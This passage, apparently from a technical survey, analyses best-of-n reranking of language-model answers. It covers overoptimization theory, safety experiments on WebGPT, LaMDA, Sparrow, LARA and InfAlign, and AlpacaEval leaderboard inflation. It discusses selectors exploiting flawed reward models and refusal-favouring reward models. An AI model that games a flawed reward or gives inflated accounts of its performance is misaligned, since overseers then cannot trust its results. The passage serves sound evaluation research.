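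Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out the general case in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They assume that each answer has a true reward, which nobody can observe, and that the reward model estimates it with an average squared error of ε² on the policy's own answers. They then study the regret, which is how far best-of-n falls short of a better comparison policy π\* in average true reward.

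Regret depends partly on coverage, which measures how readily the existing policy π produces the answers that π\* would give:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

Despite the name, a low value of *C* is good. If π\* is the existing policy restricted to its good answers, *C* is one divided by the share of answers that are good. It equals 4 when a quarter of the drafts are good and 1,000 when only one in a thousand is. Once n is large enough relative to *C*, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

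$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon^2)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where *R*ₘₐₓ is the top of the reward scale and "about" allows for a constant factor.

The term with *C* falls as n grows, because a larger set of drafts is more likely to include a good one. The square-root term grows because of the earlier limit on best-of-n, which lets selection make any answer up to n times more likely. The average squared error can therefore be up to n times larger on the answers that users see. In the example with one terrible answer, where rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε² is 0.0001, the square-root term rises from 0.04 at n = 16 to 1, the full reward range, at n = 10,000.

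Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can fall well short of the best possible method, even when a developer chooses the n that best balances the two terms. In the worst case, its regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best method's regret shrinks in proportion to ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and coverage, the regret is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best method. The best n may also differ from prompt to prompt, and a developer has no easy way to find it.

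An alternative algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, gives less weight to high scores on answers that the policy rarely produces. It draws a batch of answers and calculates a cutoff from their scores. Then it goes through answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and returns the first one it accepts. A setting controls how strongly the algorithm penalizes departures from the policy. With that setting fixed, drawing more answers can't push performance below a guaranteed level.

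Huang and colleagues tried both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions, using small open policies and four reward models. With Phi-3-Mini as the policy, best-of-8,192 using the weakest reward model lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6 percent compared with a single answer, while the pessimistic method changed it by less than 1 percent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences across the full set of tests were not statistically significant.

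The comparison also favored the new method, since it used that method's best setting but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. The result is good evidence that a pessimistic selector resists overoptimization when the reward model is weak, but it is less informative about whether such a selector outperforms best-of-n with a sensibly chosen n.

### Average reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n than the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote, by changing what they measured. They score a method by how often its answer beats a fresh answer from the policy according to the true reward, and they measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks a pair of answers in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does as well as any method that only samples and scores answers, up to a logarithmic factor, while the pessimistic method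 can do much worse.

They argue that nobody has numerical values for the true reward, because raters usually say only which answer they prefer. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, which best-of-n ignores. Doubling all of a reward model's scores leaves every choice unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error.

The two papers are consistent, as Sriraman and Block say. The worst cases for best-of-n in the earlier paper involve a few rare answers whose true rewards are very different from the rest. Such answers greatly affect the average reward but barely change the win rate, where each counts as a single win or loss.

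This difference can be serious for alignment. Suppose two chatbots are each compared with the same baseline on 100 prompts. Chatbot A is slightly better on 95 prompts, gaining 1 point on each, but writes a phishing guide on the other 5, losing 100 points on each. Chatbot B is slightly better on 90 prompts and slightly worse on 10, gaining or losing 1 point on each. A has the higher win rate, 95 percent to 90 percent, but its average reward is −4.05, while B's is 0.8. Anyone worried about the phishing guides would prefer B, though the ranking by average reward depends on the 100-point penalty, which someone has to set by judgment.

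The disagreement mostly disappears for a plain violation rate, where every answer is either acceptable or not. The win rate and the average reward then rise and fall together, as the formula with *q* and *s* showed, and a well-chosen n is close to optimal under both papers' results. The choice between the two matters when some failures are much worse than others, and average reward then seems the better measure for safety.

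Too large an n also does harm in both analyses. As a simple remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing many answers and returning one at random from the top 1/*M* by score. With *M* = 16 and 1,600 answers, the choice is among the 100 highest-scoring. Drawing more answers then makes the cutoff more precise without raising it.

This is nearly the same as resampling until an answer reaches a fixed score, a method that Beirami and colleagues compared with best-of-n. If one answer in 16 reaches the required score, resampling needs 16 drafts on average, the same number as best-of-16. Resampling wins 96.9 percent of comparisons on the selector's reward, against 94.1 percent for best-of-16, but it moves further from the policy, by 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. Whether the extra reward justifies the larger departure depends on how reliable the reward model is.

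### Softer selection

Another remedy keeps all n drafts in play. Soft best-of-n picks one at random but favors high scores, choosing draft *i* with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta r_j}},$$

where *r*ᵢ is the draft's score and β sets how strongly the scores count. At β = 0 every draft has the same chance, and as β grows the method turns into ordinary best-of-n.

For the tenant's four drafts from the beginning, soft selection with β = 5 has a 63 percent chance of showing the legal advice, 23 percent for the vague reply, 9 percent for the refusal and 5 percent for the phishing guide. Ordinary best-of-4 would have shown the legal advice every time. Random choice only adds risk when the reward model is right, as it is here, but it helps when the top score is a mistake.

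*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, as n grows, the answers from soft best-of-n approach those of an ideal policy that weighs reward against distance from the original policy. Common training methods aim for the same ideal, so a developer could in principle train a policy to give similar answers without a selector.

All the remedies limit how much selection can amplify a rare answer:

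| Method | How it picks | Most it can multiply an answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Highest score | n |
| Top slice (Sriraman and Block) | At random from the top 1/*M* | *M* |
| Pessimistic sampling (Huang and colleagues) | Accepts by distance above a cutoff | Roughly *R*ₘₐₓ divided by the strength of the penalty |
| Soft best-of-n | At random, weighted toward high scores | *e*^β, if scores run from 0 to 1 |

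Only the limit for best-of-n keeps rising as the system draws more drafts. With *M* = 16, a terrible answer that occurs once in 10,000 drafts can reach at most 0.16 percent of users, whether the system draws 1,600 drafts or a million.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, studied when soft best-of-n helps. They convert scores to percentiles, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly counts as having no error. If the reward model has no error, ordinary best-of-n has the better guarantee in their analysis. If it makes mistakes, the guarantee for ordinary best-of-n depends on the largest one, while the guarantee for the soft version depends on an average that gives large mistakes extra weight. Some intermediate β can then have the better guarantee.

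These guarantees are too loose to predict a score. In the researchers' numerical example, with 256 drafts and a policy that writes the best answer 5 percent of the time, the formula limits the regret of best-of-n to about 9.3. But rewards in the example run from 0 to 1, so regret can't exceed 1.

The experiment by Aminian and colleagues is more informative, and unlike the mathematics and coding tests, it measured safety. A small open model, OLMo 2 1B, answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, and GPT-4o rated the harmlessness of the chosen answers from 0 to 1. When a strong reward model chose the answers, harmlessness rose from about 0.5 to above 0.8 as n, the number of candidate answers, increased to 256. With a weak reward model, it stayed close to 0.5, and ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n. Soft selection reduced that decline. The pessimistic method from Huang and colleagues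 performed about as well, though Aminian and colleagues found it harder to tune.

The quality of the reward model mattered far more than the softness of the selection. The exact values may be somewhat unreliable, because the judge's instructions defined grades of 0, 1 and 2 but gave "1, 2, or 3" as examples of the format. The researchers found good values of β by trying a range. A developer doing the same would need a judge more reliable than the selector and enough graded answers to see where the curve turns down.

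## Experiments comparing the same model with and without reranking

How much reranking helps depends on how often the policy fails and how often the selector detects the failure, which only experiments can establish. In a clean experiment, the same policy would answer each prompt once, then n times with the selector choosing one answer, and a judge unrelated to the selector would grade both the single and the selected answers. The best-known experiments fall short of this because some changed the training along with the selection, and others used a judge probably trained on the same kind of data as the selector.

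### Early systems whose results included selection

The headline results for three well-known systems from 2021 and 2022 included selection among drafts. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports best-of-64 results for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to answer questions by searching the web. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google chatbot that filtered its drafts for safety and ranked the rest for quality. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presents Sparrow, a DeepMind system that chose among eight drafts.

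| System | Result with selection | Closest result without it |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Raters preferred it to human demonstrators 56% of the time | About 37% (estimate) |
| WebGPT | Raters preferred it to Reddit's top answer 69% of the time | About 51% (estimate) |
| LaMDA | 95.2% of answers safe | Unknown; 88% before safety training and filtering |
| Sparrow | Evidence supported 78% of the answers that cited any | 68% when choosing between two drafts |
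| Sparrow | Broke a rule in 8% of adversarial conversations | Not stated |

WebGPT offers the best comparison of the three. Its policy was a version of GPT-3 trained to imitate people using a text-based browser. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same policy 68 percent of the time. The reward model that picked the best-of-64 answers would have scored them higher than single answers 98.5 percent of the time, according to the n/(n + 1) formula. Selection improved the answers, but by much less than the reward model's scores would suggest.

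Nakano and colleagues didn't report how single answers fared against the demonstrators or Reddit. The formula that reward models use for preferences gives a rough estimate, because it turns each win rate into a difference between two scores, the logarithm of the odds. Subtracting the benefit of selection from the lead over the demonstrators gives

$$\ln\frac{0.56}{0.44} - \ln\frac{0.68}{0.32} \approx 0.24 - 0.75 = -0.51,$$

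which corresponds to a win rate of 37 percent. The same calculation for Reddit gives 51 percent. Both estimates assume that all the comparisons fit on a single scale. This is especially doubtful for Reddit, because those raters were new, had shorter instructions and saw answers without citations. The 37 percent is more believable, since Nakano and colleagues themselves wouldn't have expected a policy that only imitates demonstrators to beat them more than half the time. If it is roughly right, WebGPT outperformed people only as a system that made 64 attempts and had a reward model to choose among them.

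The researchers also tested WebGPT's honesty on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. 75 percent of its answers were true, and 54 percent were both true and informative. The second figure is needed because "I have no comment" counts as true, and GPT-3 gave that reply to 49 percent of the questions when its prompt encouraged caution. The researchers compared WebGPT with plain GPT-3, which had no browser, so the comparison doesn't measure how much selection contributed.

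The effect of selection is even harder to isolate in LaMDA's results. The system discarded drafts whose predicted safety was too low, then ranked the others by how sensible, specific and interesting they were. To measure safety, crowdworkers graded replies to 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot. The largest model, with 137 billion parameters, scored 88 percent after its initial training, 94.6 percent after a stage that Thoppilan and colleagues call quality and safety fine-tuning, and 95.2 percent after it also learned to look up facts.

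The stage called "fine-tuning" changed the weights, but it also introduced the safety filter and the quality ranking. The researchers didn't test these changes separately, so the 6.6-point gain can't be attributed to the weights alone. The earlier model's 88 percent also involved reranking, because that model wrote 16 drafts and returned the one that scored best on likelihood and length. These figures therefore don't show how safe the fine-tuned policy was when it generated only one response.

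The distinction between policy and selector is also less clear in LaMDA, because the same network generated and classified the drafts. Anyone who copied the weights would also get the classifier, but would still see unfiltered drafts unless they built the software to apply it.

Training and filtering mattered more than size. A LaMDA model with 2 billion parameters scored 93.8 percent with all the training and filtering, while an untreated model almost 70 times as large scored 88 percent. A ranking that mixed treated and untreated models would therefore put the smaller one first. Evasive answers probably don't explain the gain, because the largest model's share of specific answers on a separate set of ordinary conversations rose from 49.8 to 77.1 percent in the stage that introduced the filter.

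### How Sparrow weighed its rules

Sparrow used two reward models, both in training and to choose among drafts. One predicted which answer raters would prefer, and the other estimated the probability that an answer followed each of a set of rules, such as not making threats. The system wrote four drafts without evidence and four using search results, and showed the one with the highest value of

$$R = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i\right)^{1/k}.$$

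Here *r* is the preference score, *r̄* is the average preference score over a validation set, *pᵢ* is the probability that the answer follows rule *i*, and *k* is the number of rules.

The root in this formula weakens the penalty for breaking one rule. Sparrow had 23 rules in training. If the selector uses all of them, an answer certain to follow 22 but with only a 10 percent chance of following the last gets a rule factor of 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90. That answer would beat a fully compliant answer of average quality if raters preferred it about 55 percent of the time. A selector can therefore include safety in its score and still regularly choose answers that it rates as likely to break a rule.

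Sparrow did not get better at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. The formula may have contributed, but Glaese and colleagues suspected other causes. They had less training data for those rules, search results sometimes supported the bad answers, and many of the raters who gave preferences had never worked with the rules.

The version of Sparrow with the least selection still chose between two drafts, one with evidence and one without. The increase in supported answers from 68 to 78 percent therefore shows the benefit of going from two drafts to eight. The 8 percent violation rate is for the full system. Glaese and colleagues also plotted violation rates for several other versions, and attributed the drop in violations to training and the greater popularity of the answers to reranking.

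The WebGPT and Sparrow results conflict on whether reranking still helps after reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to earn higher rewards. WebGPT's raters preferred the policy trained this way to the original 58 percent of the time, but adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 reranking brought little benefit. Nakano and colleagues noted that both methods relied on the same flawed reward model, and that reinforcement learning makes a policy's drafts less varied. In Sparrow, raters preferred every kind of policy more often when it used reranking, including the one trained with reinforcement learning. This may be because Sparrow's drafts were varied by design, with half using search results.

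### Selecting until quality falls

Two of the WebGPT researchers, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then worked with Leo Gao on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies how far a developer can push selection before the answers get worse. Testing this with people would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so the three researchers used a large reward model instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth.

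A reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, labeled pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learned from those labels and ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then chose the best of n answers, and the gold model scored that answer. As n increased, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

For best-of-n, a simple curve described the change in the gold score:

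$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

The distance *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the policy's usual ones. The coefficient α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, doubling the distance takes many more drafts. If quality peaked at best-of-16, all the benefit would disappear on this curve at around best-of-4,200. A developer using a modest n is therefore more likely to lose part of the possible gain than to make answers worse than a single draft. But this is only an average, and in rare cases an answer can still be terrible.

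Larger proxies and more labeled data raised the peak gold score. A larger policy gained less from selection, but its answers didn't deteriorate more. The setting favored the proxies, which were the same type of model as the gold model and learned directly from its labels. Human raters, by contrast, disagree, and their preferences may depend on things that no reward model has learned. The gold model scored general instruction-following, so the curve can't predict a violation rate.

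Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found similar declines from overoptimization in training methods that have no separate reward model. Coste and colleagues (2023) reported that combining several reward models helped delay such declines, because a bad answer then scores well only if all of them overrate it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that combined reward models still fail when they make the same mistakes, though this was less of a problem when the models had gone through separate initial training. The theoretical work on pessimistic and soft selection added other ways to limit the declines.

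### When the selector and the judge make the same mistakes

A judge can exaggerate the benefit of reranking even if it is a different model from the selector, because the two may share mistakes. Suppose the reward model used for selection overrates answers that sound confident. Best-of-n will favor those answers, and scores from a judge with the same weakness will show a large improvement.

As a simple model, suppose the selector and the judge each score an answer as its true quality plus their own error. Quality and both errors are normally distributed with the same spread, and the errors are unrelated to quality. The system picks the answer with the highest selector score out of 20.

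| Selector's and judge's errors | True improvement | Improvement the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.98 |
| Identical | 1.32 | 2.64 |

Improvements are measured in standard deviations of answer quality. A judge that shares some of the reranker's errors overstates the improvement by half, and one with identical errors gives an estimate twice the true improvement. Grading more prompts doesn't reduce this bias. A judge whose errors are unrelated to the reranker's can be just as error-prone and still measure the average improvement correctly, as long as its scores fully reflect differences in quality. A judge that scores safe and unsafe answers almost the same would understate the improvement.

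Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, provide a useful case because they graded the same methods with two kinds of judge. Their method, LARA, gives the selector two models, a reward model *r* for helpfulness and a cost model *c* for harm. Best-of-20 then returns the answer with the highest value of

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y).$$

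The weight λ sets how much helpfulness the system gives up to avoid harm. Developers usually choose such a weight by trial and error, but LARA calculates it from a limit on the average harm score, using 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. In the paper's analysis, a higher λ always lowers this average, so a simple search can find the smallest weight that meets the limit.

The researchers first checked that the limit held, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model that they had trained to follow instructions. With λ = 0, only helpfulness counted, and the chosen answers had an average cost of −3.50, where lower is safer. The cost fell to −4.13 at a λ of about 0.6 and to −4.52 at a λ of about 17. No value of λ could bring it down to −5, because too often none of the 20 drafts was safe enough. The researchers used the same cost model to help select answers and to measure the results, so this test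 checks that the method meets its own limit but provides little evidence of safety by any other standard.

The comparison with other methods used separate graders and 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset with labels for helpfulness and harm. Two existing models served as graders: beaver-7b-unified-reward scored helpfulness, and beaver-7b-unified-cost scored harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also rated both qualities from 1 to 10. The other methods included Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO, which change the policy's weights, and CD-Q, which steers the policy as it generates each token.

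| Question | Beaver graders | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Which method had the best overall balance? | Safe-RLHF | Safe-RLHF |
| How did best-of-20 compare with SafeDPO? | More helpful, similar on harm | About equal |
| What happened when the selector ignored harm? | Answers became highly harmful | Little changed |
| How did CD-Q do? | Low harm, but less helpful than the starting policy | Much better |

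Chittepu and colleagues call the two sets of rankings "broadly consistent", and Safe-RLHF came first in both. The judges' scores differed much more on how much the selector's safety term helped. Leaving it out would produce far more harmful answers by the Beaver graders' scores, but by GPT-4o-mini's scores the chosen answers would be almost equally safe either way.

Part of the reason may be that the selectors and the Beaver graders had learned similar preferences. The researchers trained the selectors on BeaverTails. They don't say what data the graders were trained on, but the graders come from PKU-Alignment, whose training code the researchers also used. The selectors and graders were different models, but their training probably overlapped.

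Chittepu and colleagues instead conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a general impression of quality, which would make it insensitive to a tradeoff between them. They base this on the correlation between its ratings for the two, which was 0.73 across all methods and weights, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver graders. They therefore recommend the Beaver graders for measuring the tradeoff.

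The explanation is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. A low correlation shows that the Beaver graders score helpfulness and harm separately, but not that they measure harm correctly. A selector trained on similar labels would also tend to produce the differences that those graders detect. Both explanations could be partly right. To separate them, the researchers could ask people to rate the answers chosen with and without the safety term, or use a harm grader trained on unrelated data.

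For now, the experiment supports the claim that Safe-RLHF did best by either standard, but it doesn't show how much safer the safety term made the answers. Shared data also doesn't clearly give best-of-20 an advantage over Safe-RLHF or SafeDPO, since the researchers used the same training and evaluation protocol for those methods.

In WebGPT, human raters compared the model's answers with demonstrators' answers using the same procedure that had produced the reward model's training data. This makes sense if the procedure captures what users want, but the 56 percent preference rate then measures success by the same standard the reward model had learned for selecting answers. The comparison with Reddit answers partly checked for this by using new raters.

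### Training a policy for reranking

The experiments described so far add a selector to an existing policy. A developer who knows that a product will use reranking can also train the policy for it. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) shows that the best policy to use with reranking differs from the best policy for generating a single response.

A policy that mixes excellent and mediocre answers can do well under reranking. Suppose a steady policy and an uneven policy are each compared with the same base policy. Every answer from the steady policy is better than 70 percent of the base policy's answers. Each answer from the uneven policy is equally likely to be better than 95 percent or 35 percent of the base policy's answers. When n is more than one, the base policy is reranked in the same way as the policy compared with it. The selector and the judge always rank answers correctly.

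| Policy | Wins with one answer | Wins with best of four | Wins with worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | 24% | 99% |
| Uneven | 65% | 76% | 83% |

The steady policy does better when each policy answers once, but much worse when each shows the best of its four answers. It wins only 24 percent of the best-of-four comparisons because at least one of the base policy's four answers is usually above the base policy's own 70th percentile. The steady policy is better again under worst-of-four, the measure that matters against attackers. Neither policy changes between the columns, so their ranking depends entirely on the procedure.

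InfAlign applies this idea by changing the reward during training. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the base policy and replaced a new answer's raw reward with its percentile *u* among those 100, which puts rewards for different prompts on a common scale. Raw scores were distributed quite differently across the ten prompts they checked, so the same score could be high for one prompt and ordinary for another. This is a problem for a filter with a fixed threshold, but not for best-of-n.

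The researchers then transformed the percentile. For best-of-four they used

$$\Phi(u) = e^{10u},$$

which gives nearly all the reward to the top answers. Moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the very top adds about 13,900 to the reward, while moving one from the bottom to the middle adds only 147. For worst-of-four they used −*e*^(−10*u*), which does the opposite. Nearly all the reward then comes from improving the worst answers, and there is almost nothing to gain from making a good answer excellent.

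Balashankar and colleagues tested InfAlign on PaLM-2 S, a Google model, using public data on helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. They compared policies at similar distances from the base policy, so that a method couldn't score higher just by changing the policy more. With best-of-n, InfAlign's win rates were up to 3 percent higher than the best competing method's for helpfulness and up to 8 percent higher for summaries. With worst-of-n, its win rate for harmlessness was up to 5 percent higher.

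These gains are the largest in the study, and they are fairly modest. The judge, PaLM-2 M, was larger than the reward model but came from the same family and was trained on the same datasets, so shared mistakes may have affected the figures. It predicted human preferences with about 77 percent accuracy on each dataset, close to the rate at which people agree with one another.

The experiment shows that training aimed at reranking can improve reranked results. The reversal in the table is a stronger claim, which follows from the theory. Calculations by Balashankar and colleagues support it, since training rewards that were optimal or nearly optimal for a single answer were worse for best-of-four. But their written results don't include a pair of real policies whose order reversed.

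If a developer trains a policy for best-of-n and also sells access to it without the selector, those customers may get worse answers than they would from a conventionally trained policy. Readers couldn't tell this from a reranked alignment score. Training a policy to perform well without a selector suits a developer who plans to release the weights.

### Predicting the benefit from the selector's accuracy

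Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicts how much it will help as a selector. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing earns 25 percent.

Across the 113 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the average best-of-16 result was 0.87, so benchmark scores account for about three quarters of the variation in results. The ability to spot factual errors was the best predictor, and the mathematics section was especially predictive of results in mathematics and coding. A program could check the answers to most of the tests, so the shared-judge problem hardly applies.

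Accuracy predicted performance less well when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for training. Policies trained with reward models that scored from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark performed similarly well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models worked badly because they had been built from a different starting model than the policy. A reward model that works well for reranking may therefore be a poor choice for training.

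The correlation of 0.87 also doesn't extend to safety, because none of the best-of-16 tests measured it. Several reward models scored above 95 percent on the benchmark's safety section, but the correct answer there is always a refusal, and the three wrong answers all comply. A reward model that scored refusals above all other answers would get a perfect score. If a developer used that model to choose among drafts answering the tenant's question about small claims court, it would pick a refusal whenever there was one.

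None of the experiments above reports over-refusal alongside violations. LaMDA's specificity ratings and Sparrow's preference ratings are the nearest substitutes, since an evasive chatbot would score badly on both. Neither measures how often the selector replaced a useful answer with a refusal. LARA's helpfulness scores don't either, because they come from the same prompts as its harm scores.

### From small open models to frontier products

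Most of the recent experiments use open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These models are useful for studying how reranking works because researchers can keep every draft, swap the selector and leave everything else unchanged. Some of the findings should hold for policies of any size. A selector with a flawed score will favor answers that exploit the flaw, and a judge related to the selector will tend to overrate those answers.

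The size of the effect in LARA is much harder to generalize to frontier models. LARA's policies had only basic instruction training before the researchers added a selector, while frontier developers train their models heavily for safety. If a policy breaks a standard in 0.1 percent of answers, even a perfect selector can lower the violation rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Reranking may help more on adversarial prompts, where failures are more common, but only if the drafts differ enough for at least one to be safe.

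The LaMDA results give some evidence on how model size affects the benefit, though they combine the effects of training and filtering. Together, the two cut the share of unsafe answers from 15.2 to 6.2 percent in the smallest model and from 12 to 4.8 percent in the largest. Both are reductions of about 60 percent, so the relative benefit didn't shrink as the model grew. All of these models were far weaker than current products and had no safety training to start with.

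A frontier developer can probably build a better reward model than the ones in these experiments. It might also use the policy itself to choose among the drafts, in which case the selector could miss the same dangers that the policy missed when writing. Experiments on small models can show that the choice of selector matters, but not which kind a particular product uses.

A developer with a best-of-n product could run the missing comparison between single-sample and reranked scores with little extra work, because the system already generates the drafts. For each test prompt, the developer would pick one draft at random before any selection and have an unrelated judge grade both that draft and the selector's chosen answer. The random drafts would give the single-sample score and the chosen answers would give the reranked score, both from the same run of the same policy.

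## Published rankings with unequal inference compute

A few developers have published both a reranked score and a single-sample score for the same policy. The best examples come from AlpacaEval, a Stanford leaderboard where several entrants in early 2024 listed reranked systems beside models that had answered each prompt once. AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows instructions, and its maintainers state on its website that it doesn't evaluate safety. However, it does show how far reranking can move an entry up a public leaderboard.

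### Best-of-16 on AlpacaEval

Every entrant on the AlpacaEval leaderboard answers the same 805 instructions, as does a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo (Dubois, Galambosi et al., *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the entrant's answer is better than the baseline's, and the average over all instructions is the entrant's win rate. Entrants generated their own answers, so they could, for example, write sixteen for each instruction and submit the best to be compared with the baseline's single answer.

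Snorkel AI, a company that sells tools for preparing training data, entered a model with 7 billion parameters in January 2024 and reported its scores with and without reranking. With one answer per instruction, the model had a win rate of 30.2 percent and ranked third. When PairRM, a small reward model that compares answers two at a time, selected the best of 16 answers, the win rate was 34.9 percent and the model ranked second, behind GPT-4 Turbo.

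Snorkel had already used PairRM in training. The policy generated five answers to each prompt, PairRM ranked them, and training moved the policy toward the top answer and away from the bottom one. Snorkel repeated this three times. The single-answer score therefore already reflected PairRM's rankings, yet selecting with PairRM still added 4.6 points. This is closer to Sparrow's result than to WebGPT's, where combining reranking with reinforcement learning brought little extra benefit.

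Two more pairs are available, for Samba-CoE-v0.2, from the chip company SambaNova, and Yi-34B-Chat, an open Chinese model. Dubois and colleagues list the selected versions as of March 2024. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's copy of the leaderboard, has the single-answer figures for Yi. The length-controlled columns adjust for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Policy | Win rate, one answer | Win rate, selected answer | Length-controlled, one answer | Length-controlled, selected answer |
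|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samba-CoE-v0.2 | 21.8% | 27.0% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
| Snorkel's model | 30.2% | 34.9% | Below 27.6% | 30.0% |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 29.7% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 28.8% |

(Snorkel's single-answer version isn't among the top 15 on the length-controlled list, which ends at 27.6 percent.)

Selection raised the ordinary win rate by a modest 1.5 to 5.2 points, but the entries were close together. On the length-controlled list, Samba-CoE-v0.2 ranked 15th with one answer and 8th with best-of-16. The entries in between included Claude 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, both listed without a selector.

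The labels were inconsistent. "Samba-CoE-v0.2-best-of-16" includes the number of drafts but not the selector, while "pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat" includes only the selector. A reader unfamiliar with PairRM would probably have taken the Yi entry for another model.

### What the length adjustment removes

Dubois and colleagues introduced the adjustment because entrants could raise their scores by writing more. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50 to 64.3 percent, a bigger increase than any in the table, without any extra drafts.

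Their method fits a regression to the judge's preferences. It predicts the probability that entrant *m* beats baseline *b* on instruction *x* as

$$\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\tanh(\Delta)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big),$$

where Δ is the standardized difference in length between the two answers and γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate if both answers had been equally long. With this change, AlpacaEval's rankings matched those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, more closely, and the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

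The regression has no term for selection. If a selector helps by choosing longer answers, that part of the gain goes into the length term, and the adjustment removes it. The rest goes into the term labeled "model". Samba's gain shrank from 5.2 to 3.9 points after the adjustment, while Yi's hardly changed. Dubois and colleagues wanted scores to depend less on the prompt because "users usually think of evaluations of models rather than the entire system". The same reasoning would apply to a selector.

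Snorkel's entry fell the most, with its best-of-16 score dropping from 34.9 to 30.0 percent and its rank from second to tenth. Snorkel AI had asked for an adjustment after noticing that both the judge and its own reward model favored long answers. This is the same problem of shared mistakes as in the LARA experiment, but here it involved a public ranking and the developer reported it.

PairRM also reads at most 412 tokens of each answer, according to LLM-Blender, the project that released it, and this limitation matters more for safety. Snorkel's selected answers averaged 2,616 characters, or roughly 600 tokens, so PairRM probably didn't process the end of many of them. It could therefore choose an answer that becomes dangerous only in its last third. PairRM has some ability to judge harm, since it agreed with human labels on 84 percent of the harmlessness comparisons in a standard test.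 But AlpacaEval doesn't show whether it made Snorkel's answers safer.

*Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) reports larger gains on the same 805 instructions. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 generated 16 answers to each instruction, and a selector model picked the best by working backward, estimating how likely the prompt was given each answer. This put the length-controlled win rate 8 points above the leaderboard's single-answer figure of 24.4 percent. When Gemini Pro scored its own answers instead, the win rate was 5 points lower, so most of the gain depended on the selector.

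*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter policy that reached 50.5 percent with ordinary answers and 61.6 percent with best-of-n, which put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. The selector, Starling-RM-34B, was almost five times the size of the policy, so calling this a 7-billion-parameter model that beats GPT-4 Omni would leave out most of the system's parameters. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) found that language models instructed to act as judges can also raise length-controlled win rates when they choose among answers.

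### Disputes over capability scores, 2023 to 2025

Large developers had similar arguments over tests of knowledge and mathematics. These tests measure capability, not alignment, and two of the three cases involve voting instead of a reward model.

When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it advertised a score of 90.0 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against 86.4 percent for GPT-4. Gemini generated 32 chains of reasoning for each question. The system used the majority answer if enough chains agreed, and otherwise used the model's single most likely answer. GPT-4's score came from one answer per question, after a prompt with five worked examples.

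Google's technical report also gave the matching figures:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of reasoning with the voting rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

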